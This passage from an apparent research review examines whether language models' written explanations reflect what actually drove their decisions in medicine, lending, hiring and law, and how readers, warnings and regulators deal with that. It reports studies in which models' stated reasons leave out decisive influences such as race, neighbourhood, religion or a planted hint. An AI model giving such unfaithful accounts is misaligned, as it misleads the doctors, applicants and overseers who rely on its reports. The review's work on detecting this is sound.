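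Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a concept changed 39.8 per cent of wrong answers but only 21.2 per cent of correct ones. They suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. But removals changed the answer most on questions where the model had already given different answers to the same prompt. Models are often unsure when they are wrong, so almost any edit might change the answer. In the paper's worked example, one concept counted as causal was DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own diagnosis. It doesn't appear in the case as printed, so it's unclear what, if anything, was removed.

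*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews ways of assessing clinical reasoning and identifies faithfulness as the weakest area. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found only one clinical study that removed details in this way, though they didn't attempt an exhaustive search.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search two Gemma-2 models for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note described a Black or a white patient. The feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine and prison. They then raised its activation while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent.

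The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the explanations gave race as a reason, even though the prompt had told the model to begin by stating the patient's race. In a sample case, the answer changed from no to yes, and the explanation cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

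This experiment is one of the few in these fields to compare the effect of an internal intervention with the same model's stated reasoning. It shows that a factor can drive a medical judgement without appearing in the explanation. It doesn't show how often race has this hidden effect on ordinary notes, because the researchers raised the feature artificially and the feature also tracks drugs and prison. The models also answered before explaining, so the result is little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

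Finding such a feature doesn't guarantee that the model can be corrected. Ahsan and Wallace reduced bias in simple tasks by switching the feature off, but had less success on realistic clinical tasks. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that, in clinical triage, internal methods couldn't correct models' errors even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

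### When an unfaithful explanation helps a doctor

A doctor may not need to know how a model arrived at Chediak-Higashi syndrome. If the explanation cites the child's silver hair and the vacuoles in the blood smear, the doctor can check both and judge whether they support the diagnosis. Used this way, the explanation is an argument whose value depends on the medical evidence. Jiang and colleagues largely assess clinical reasoning this way. They score what a response shows and treat how the model produced it as a separate question.

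Physicians do seem able to judge such arguments. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm.

This defence works well when the doctor can check the conclusion as well as the reasons, as when a blood smear helps settle a diagnosis. No examination can settle whether a patient will become belligerent. In the sample case from Ahsan and Wallace, a doctor could confirm that the patient was anxious and on medication, find nothing wrong with the explanation, and put a warning in the notes. But many patients fit that description, and the doctor would have to compare the model's answers across patients to discover that it is more likely to treat those facts as a warning sign for some than for others.

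A sound explanation can also make a model look like an independent second opinion when it isn't. Suppose a referral letter suggests the wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, as the models in the hint test did. The explanation may give plausible medical reasons without mentioning the letter, and the doctor would then count two opinions in favour of the diagnosis when there is only one.

Patients have even less protection. Ten lay people rated the same forum answers, and they gave all three models similarly favourable marks.

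### Credit

A refused borrower can confirm that the stated debt ratio is correct, but this doesn't show that the ratio caused the refusal. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated reasons depend on the applicant's neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version included the actual neighbourhood's income level and minority share, and the other included those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own details stayed the same, and the software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences in output.

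Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent of the white-neighbourhood versions.

The models chose their reasons from nine standard codes that US lenders use. Even when a model refused both versions, the reasons often differed:

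| Model and neighbourhoods | Reason given | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

Both versions of the form had the same ratio of loan size to property value, which was the form's direct measure of collateral. The forms contained no credit history, so that reason had no basis unless the model counted missing information against the applicant. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have missed the difference in its reasons.

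None of the nine codes covers the neighbourhood, so a model could have disclosed the neighbourhood's influence only by choosing "Other". The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have named the neighbourhood in their own words. The models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, and asking them to be fair raised that number to 35.

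The effects may be smaller in practice. The forms lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and the researchers used a prompt format the models hadn't been trained on.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied the free-text explanations seven models gave for decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions. A language model suggested possible influences and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them. Most of the undisclosed effects they found were between 2 and 6 percentage points. On 2,500 loan applications, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair, it treated a debt ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit for the other. The model cited religion in only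 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

That percentage probably understates how often the model disclosed a real influence, because some decisions may have flipped by chance. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Religion must account for at least the difference, about 93 decisions. In the other flips, the model may have been right to leave religion out. The model cited religion in about 43 flips. Even if all 43 were among the 93, the model did not mention religion in more than half of the decisions that religion changed.

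Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Its responses on loans tended to describe such factors as irrelevant, but a reader would need a test to know whether that was true.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model showed no racial gap in its decisions, but its activations differed between the two groups. Adding a large multiple of that difference to the activations at certain layers could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction, but far fewer in the other. The researchers could not trace the difference to particular sparse autoencoder features.

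They conclude that testing outputs is not enough, because a hostile prompt or slight retraining could make the bias affect the model's outputs. That is a reasonable security concern, but it doesn't show that race influenced the ordinary decisions. The model answered only "A" or "B". If it had also given reasons that left out race, those reasons might have been faithful. These studies offer only behavioural evidence on whether lending models' stated reasons are faithful.

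### Hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models which seemed fair in simple résumé tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Chance may explain some of these changes, but probably not all, since the overall gap was 10 to 11 points.

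The researchers then found the directions in open models' activations that tracked race and gender, and moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This usually reduced the gap to under 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the directions using unrelated prompts. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race produced the gap. However, the researchers read the reasoning of commercial models and edited the activations of open ones, so they didn't check any model's reasoning against its own activations.

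### Law

Legal reasoning normally names the rule it applies, which gives researchers something specific to change. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, told seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct one 66.7 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the authority, kept the facts the same, and counted how many verdicts changed:

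| Task | What changed | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights and US Supreme Court cases | The article or area of law in question | 30.0–76.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | The obligation in question | 43.3–50.0% |
| Choosing what a US court decision held | The name of the cited case | 0–21.7% |

The paper's title claims more than these results support. The same facts may violate both human rights articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict can be correct. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider cases whose correct answers differ the better test. In the last task, they replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text, which might well be enough for a lawyer to choose the right answer.

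Other evidence suggests that the models did respond to the law. In one set of human rights cases, swapping the article changed 31.0 to 58.6 per cent of verdicts, while rewording the question changed only 13.8 to 23.3 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 30 cases per model. The 95 per cent interval for the highest figure is 41.4 to 75.9 per cent.

The researchers also used the activations at the end of each sentence to estimate which verdict the model was heading towards. The verdict never settled before the model first named the authority, but the models usually named it in their opening sentence, as the prompt encouraged them to. Sadhu and colleagues don't claim that this shows whether the authority caused the verdict. They suggest activation patching to test that but didn't run it, so their causal evidence is behavioural.

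Training can improve the quality of legal reasoning without necessarily making it faithful. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to work through Chinese criminal cases in a fixed order, from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence, and rewarded steps that were consistent with each other. Three legal experts rated reasoning steps from 800 test cases, and their ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.72 with the automatic scores used as rewards. Well-ordered reasoning is easier for a lawyer to check, but a model could learn to write consistent steps without relying on them for its verdict.

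### Which checks are possible, and for whom?

Behavioural tests are feasible in all five fields, but the person affected by a decision can rarely run them. Internal methods require open weights or the developer's help in every field.

| Field | A practical test | Who can usually run it | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Remove an object from a recorded scene | The developer, or anyone with an open model and recordings | Labelled objects and the car's path |
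| Medicine | Change a finding or add a misleading suggestion | The hospital or a researcher | Confirmed diagnoses, and dangers that triage missed |
| Credit | Change the neighbourhood or name | The lender, or an auditor with access | Repayments, and lenders' reasons for past refusals |
| Hiring | Change details that suggest race or gender | The employer, the software supplier or an auditor | Later job performance, but only for people hired |
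| Law | Change a decisive fact or the governing rule | Anyone who can send the model a case | The court's decision and the authorities it cited |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that measures how much a single hiring decision changes when the auditor neutralises details that hint at a protected characteristic. The auditor only needs to be able to send queries to the system, but a rejected candidate can seldom do even this.

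The independent records can show whether an answer was right, but not why the model gave it. Agarwal and colleagues compared their models' reasons with those of the original lenders and found little overlap, between 0.21 and 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the model had used the reasons it gave.

Researchers have to build in the true reasons to know them in advance. *LIBERTy* (2026) does part of this for hiring, using artificial CVs in which gender affects a candidate's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. Arcuschin and colleagues went further and instructed a model to favour certain applicants, either openly or in secret. Their test caught 85 per cent of the secret biases and never flagged an openly stated bias as hidden.

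## How should users be told what an explanation does not show?

An applicant refused by a bank usually has only the explanation the bank sends, and few people outside the bank can test it. Controlled experiments give some idea of how readers react to such explanations and to warnings about them. Most of these experiments measure whether readers notice wrong answers, but a reader can accept a correct answer and still be misled about what produced it.

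### What explanations do to readers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A fictional AI called Theta supplied an answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of people who then answered correctly:

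| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence without helping them judge whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. They measured how often a reader gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who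 read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. In a second experiment, long explanations made readers more confident than a bare "I am sure" or "I am not sure", but readers scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. The models are now old, but the result is at least as much about readers as about models.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared the kinds of text that users of reasoning models see. Five groups of 25 people judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong:

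| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract describes raw chains as persuasive but not informative. However, people who saw the chain accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is a better result than the abstract suggests. People shown arguments on both sides did best on wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference could be due to chance.

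Participants in the same experiment also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, which bears more directly on faithfulness. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the raw chains. But a different model had written the arguments without seeing the chain, so it had no information about how the AI reached its answer.

### Would it be better to withhold the reasoning?

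Even if explanations lead people to accept some wrong answers, Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that a bank or hospital would usually do more harm than good by withholding them. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Compared with readers who saw only the answer, readers who also saw an explanation would get about 99 more of those 900 cases right and about 5 more of the other 100 wrong. Withholding explanations would make sense only if each of the 5 mistakes they cause did about 20 times as much harm as each of the 99 they prevent. The study's questions were unusually hard, so the exact ratio won't carry over to other tasks.

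Explanations can help people catch an AI model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People answered 72.5 per cent correctly with the model's explanations and 48.5 per cent with its predictions alone. The model was right 60 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its explanations still answered correctly 47.5 per cent of the time.

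What readers could check may explain the difference between the two experiments. An LSAT question generally contains the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the bad step. To check a paragraph about the water content of lungs, the reader has to open a source. A refused applicant is in between, able to check the stated facts but not how they affected the decision.

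### Doctors who read a model's reasons

Professionals have more knowledge to check explanations against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

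Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out steps and 75 per cent when it didn't. In cases where the advice was equally accurate in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. But that comparison left out cases where the AI's help may have mattered most, and the steps still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice.

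The third kind of advice was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Doctors use this format to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but here it seemed to have the opposite effect. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent when a wrong diagnosis came with steps.

Citing sources does not always protect doctors from an AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in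 only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the pattern is worrying for a loan officer, because a correct debt ratio in the model's explanation is rather like a supporting citation. An officer who checks the ratio and finds it correct may then trust the recommendation more than the check justifies.

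### What readers notice in a chain

Readers are worst at noticing a missing premise or step, which is the fault that matters most here. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, together with its reasoning. The researchers had left some chains of reasoning intact and damaged others. People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of chains with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the intact chains, so some of the 39.4 per cent were probably guesses.

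Even that may be optimistic for the loan case, because Park and colleagues' participants had the picture and text in front of them and could see what the reasoning had skipped. An applicant who reads about debt and employment has no such clue that the postcode mattered. A confident tone also reduced the odds that readers would report an error by about 40 per cent, while their trust in the model hardly changed.

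People's preferences are a poor guide to which format to use. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of laying out reasoning with 50 participants. With the most popular format, a plan followed by the steps that carry it out, participants located 57.1 per cent of planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 19.2 per cent of correct chains. With an ordinary step-by-step chain, they located 95.5 per cent of planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of correct chains. The study was small, and the formats also differed in length and wording.

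A reader can find an arithmetic slip in an explanation without knowing which steps produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites research in which readers failed to identify the causal relations between steps.

### What developers tell users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose that they show summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, but mainly in documentation for programmers. A doctor using a hospital's product or an applicant reading a bank's letter has little reason to look there.

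ChatGPT warns users that "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," but this warning is about the answer. A user could confirm that the answer is right and still believe that the displayed reasoning describes how the model reached it. Some developers have also removed warnings. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes an MIT researcher who thinks that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less and use the products more.

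A label beside the reasoning could be short and still accurate. For a summary, it might read: "This is a summary of text the model wrote before answering. Both the summary and the original may leave out things that affected the answer." For an explanation requested after the answer, it might read: "The model wrote this after answering. It may not describe how the model reached its answer."

### Do warnings work?

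A common objection is that people ignore warnings. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT wording on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. They changed their answer 15.3 per cent of the time without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it.

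The title is a little too strong. The students already gave the advice little weight, so a warning had little trust to reduce. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, from 0.46 to 2.59, is also consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction. But TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) also reports that a research review found warning labels may be a weak safeguard. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones.

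The opposite objection is that people will heed warnings and reject useful explanations. A warning that is identical in every case can't help readers decide which explanations to doubt, so it either does nothing or lowers trust in good and bad explanations alike. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and such a warning makes readers reject 10 more of the 100. On average, they will reject 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones.

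Both objections are much weaker against information that varies from case to case. Three of the explanations Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time in those cases and 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers responded strongly to wording such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the responses in which that wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging how far to trust the model, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

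### More specific statements

A confidence statement indicates how likely the answer is to be right, but not whether the stated reasons are faithful. A model may be almost certain to refuse an applicant and still leave the postcode's influence out of its explanation. Colour-coded confidence signals have the same limitation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes such signals as part of a trial with physicians.

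Developers could mark individual steps instead. Kim and colleagues cite studies that highlighted uncertain passages or added expressions of doubt, but only some of these changes helped. Marking how much a step influenced the answer would also require causal tests, because Du and colleagues found that the text only partly reveals a step's importance. Without such tests, the marks could give readers a false sense of precision.

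The result of an input swap is easier to explain, provided the reader also sees how much the model's decisions vary when it processes the same form repeatedly. An applicant needs these results for their own form, not an average over many people.

Showing where methods disagree is better suited to specialists than to applicants, although even the specialists in Krishna and colleagues' study mostly had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. The bank should tell an applicant what the disagreement means for their case: "We could not establish whether your postcode affected this decision."

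### Two notices for the refused applicant

Suppose the applicant has a debt ratio of 48 per cent and has spent eight months in the current job. A misleading notice might read:

> We have refused your application. Our AI carefully considered everything you told us. It decided that your debt ratio is too high and your employment too short. Your postcode played no part. We attach its full reasoning so that you can check the decision yourself. AI can make mistakes.

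Now suppose the bank has run the applicant's form 200 times unchanged and 200 times with each of three changes. An accurate notice, with invented results, might read:

> We have refused your application. A computer program recommended this and a loan officer agreed. The program wrote that your debt ratio (48 per cent) is too high and that eight months in your job is too short. Explanations like this can leave out things that affected the result, so we tested your application. The program does not always give the same recommendation, so we ran each version 200 times. It recommended refusal 180 times with your application as you sent it, 40 times with a debt ratio of 30 per cent, 150 times with three years in your job, and 176 times with a postcode from a richer area. Your debt ratio made the most difference. We found no clear effect from your postcode, but it could have raised your chance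 of refusal by up to about 8 percentage points without our test detecting it. We did not test your name, your employer's address or combinations of details. You can call us if any of these figures about you are wrong, or if you want another officer to decide without seeing the program's recommendation.

The misleading notice presents the model's text as a record of its decision. "Carefully considered everything" describes a process that nobody at the bank observed. The accurate notice separates what the program wrote from what the bank found by testing, and it states the officer's part in the decision. It also states that the program's recommendations vary, which readers can't tell from "It decided".

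No such test could establish the claim "Your postcode played no part". The difference between 180 and 176 refusals is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to 8. The accurate notice gives the upper end of that interval. It also lists details the bank didn't test, such as the applicant's name, so that the applicant won't assume the bank tested them and found no effect.

The attached reasoning would probably make the misleading notice more convincing. If the bank uses a commercial model, calling the attachment "full reasoning" is likely to be false, because the bank has only a summary. Even the raw chain of thought wouldn't let applicants check whether the postcode mattered. The bank should supply the text, suitably labelled, to anyone who asks for it, but in the letter itself the test results are more useful than the reasoning.

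Finally, the warning "AI can make mistakes" gives the applicant nothing to act on. The accurate notice identifies facts to correct and offers a new decision. It also shows that a lower debt ratio would have helped most, although it would not guarantee approval.

The accurate version requires 800 runs per applicant, and a bank might run them only for borderline cases or on request. If it hasn't run them, it should write, "We have not tested whether these reasons, or other details on your form, affected the recommendation." If the postcode test had shown a large effect, the bank should withdraw the refusal and have someone decide again without the model, not just improve the wording.

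Kim and colleagues advise testing such designs with users before deployment. The bank could show both notices to a few hundred people and ask whether the postcode might have affected the decision. The right answer is "possibly", and the bank should rewrite any version that leads most readers to answer "no".

### The loan officer and the engineer

The loan officer needs the test results before deciding whether to accept the recommendation. The model's reasons are useful as claims to check against the file, preferably set out in a plain sequence of steps beside the best arguments for approval. The officer also needs to know how often the model's explanations leave out a factor that mattered. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Barez and colleagues suggest that systems for human oversight should report how often a model admits using a hint.

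It may also help if officers record their own decision first, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. That doesn't stop them from giving up a correct answer, but it lets the bank track how often they do so and which explanations persuaded them.

An engineer looking for the cause of a fault needs much more detail than the applicant does: the raw chain of thought where available, every test run, the exact model version and settings, and any results on which the methods disagree. Most of this would make the applicant's answer harder to find, but the bank should keep it so that an engineer or outside auditor can later check every figure in the notice.

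## What do regulators ask for, and what can they be told?

An applicant can test very little, but a regulator can usually ask a bank for its records and sometimes for access to the model. Some laws require the bank to give the actual reasons for a decision. Others require it to document and test its system, or to give a refused applicant something they can challenge. Most of these laws were written without chains of thought in mind, so the bank must work out from the wording whether a chain of thought would satisfy them.

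### A refused phone contract in Austria

The most important European judgment on this subject is case C-203/22. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to fully automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied also showed her credit standing as very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

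The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment on 27 February 2025. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. For chains of thought, "actually" is the most important word, because even a plausible explanation of CK's assessment doesn't meet this standard if the company assessed her in another way.

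Sending the applicant everything would not meet the standard either. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent fifty pages of raw chain of thought, or an attribution graph, would therefore probably not meet the standard, even if the material were perfectly faithful.

Instead, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. An input swap measures this. A letter telling the applicant how often the model recommended refusal when their debt ratio was lowered comes close to what the Court described. But the Court left the Austrian court to decide whether such information would be enough for CK. A few swaps also may not reveal the general principle behind a decision.

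It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula, the value the agency attached to each of her details, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the rule she was given produced those scores. The Court didn't adopt this list, but it held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it reported to her and the result of the real assessment. An applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation, but may need a regulator or a court to check whether it is true.

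This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the loan example an officer agreed to the refusal, but the right may still apply. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank's refusals may therefore be covered if its officers accept nearly every recommendation, even if they sign each refusal.

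### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that describe its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

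Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that people make based on the system's output, so it would still apply if a loan officer made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

An EU regulation delaying parts of the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the requirements in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in section 2. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's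 *Digital Omnibus AI* explains.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the delayed sections, so it seems to apply already. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in a delayed section (Chapter III, section 1). A bank could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, which would leave Article 86 with nothing to cover until then. It is safer for the bank to answer requests under Article 86 now.

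Articles 13 and 14 don't require developers to give the true causes of each decision. A developer could offer the chain of thought as an aid to interpretation, but the instructions for the system should then state how often the chain omits a factor that affected the decision. Displaying the chain without this information could work against Article 14, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

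Article 86 is harder to satisfy with a chain of thought alone. "Main elements of the decision" is vaguer than "actually applied", but an explanation that left out a decisive postcode would surely miss a main element. The chain of thought also can't describe the officer's part in the decision, because the model wrote it before the officer saw the case.

### The Model Report

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that follow its safety chapter send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin points out that the code makes this kind of reporting part of what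 developers file with the AI Office. The report should include information relevant to judging whether safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans.

The Model Report documents large-scale risks, such as models that help build weapons or escape human control. It doesn't explain individual decisions, and a refused applicant has no right to see it. It could still help a bank indirectly. If a developer reports that its new model does less of its reasoning in words, the bank's old tests of the model's explanations may no longer be valid. The bank needs to know about such changes, so its contract should require the developer to disclose them.

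### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law comes closest to requiring faithful reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

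The official commentary on the regulation requires a lender's stated reasons for refusal to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car, which a lender must disclose if it was a reason for refusal, and the same would be true of a postcode.

This requirement is still narrower than faithfulness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. A list of reasons could therefore meet the rule without describing how the model combined them.

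The commentary also describes ways to identify the principal reasons when a lender scores applicants with points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

A language model doesn't award points, but the bank can imitate this method by replacing each entry on the form with one that is typical of people who were only just approved. In the invented results in the letter to the applicant, the model recommended refusal in 180 of 200 runs of the original form. If a debt ratio of 30 per cent, three years in the job and the richer postcode are typical of that group, the effects on the refusal rate are:

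debt ratio: (180 − 40) / 200 = 70 percentage points

time in job: (180 − 150) / 200 = 15 percentage points

postcode: (180 − 176) / 200 = 2 percentage points, which could be chance

The bank would give the debt ratio as the first reason and short employment as the second. The model's own text gave the same two reasons, but the bank would rely on the tests to justify sending them. A US regulator might or might not accept this method as similar enough to those in the commentary. It would at least be easier to defend than copying reasons from the chain of thought, or letting the model choose from a standard list that may lack the real reason. The list in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, for example, had no entry for neighbourhood.

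The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Agencies can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. In November 2025, the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, mainly on indirect discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes, but it didn't propose changing the requirement to give reasons.

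### Supervisors in Canada and Britain

Financial supervisors care more about whether a bank controls its models than about the reasons given to one applicant. Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued *Guideline E-23*, which covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it for every stage of a model's life. The guideline applies in proportion to factors including a firm's size, complexity and risk.

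OSFI defines a model as having components for input, processing and presenting results in a useful form. The reasons a model writes for a loan officer are arguably part of the result, so a bank would have to check them as well as the recommendation.

Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) lists comprehensive documentation among the guideline's main components and advises companies that supply banks to prepare for stricter demands. Those demands could help a bank that uses a commercial model, because only the developer can run methods that examine the model's internals. But a well-documented model can still give an applicant false reasons for a decision, and documentation alone gives the applicant nothing to contest.

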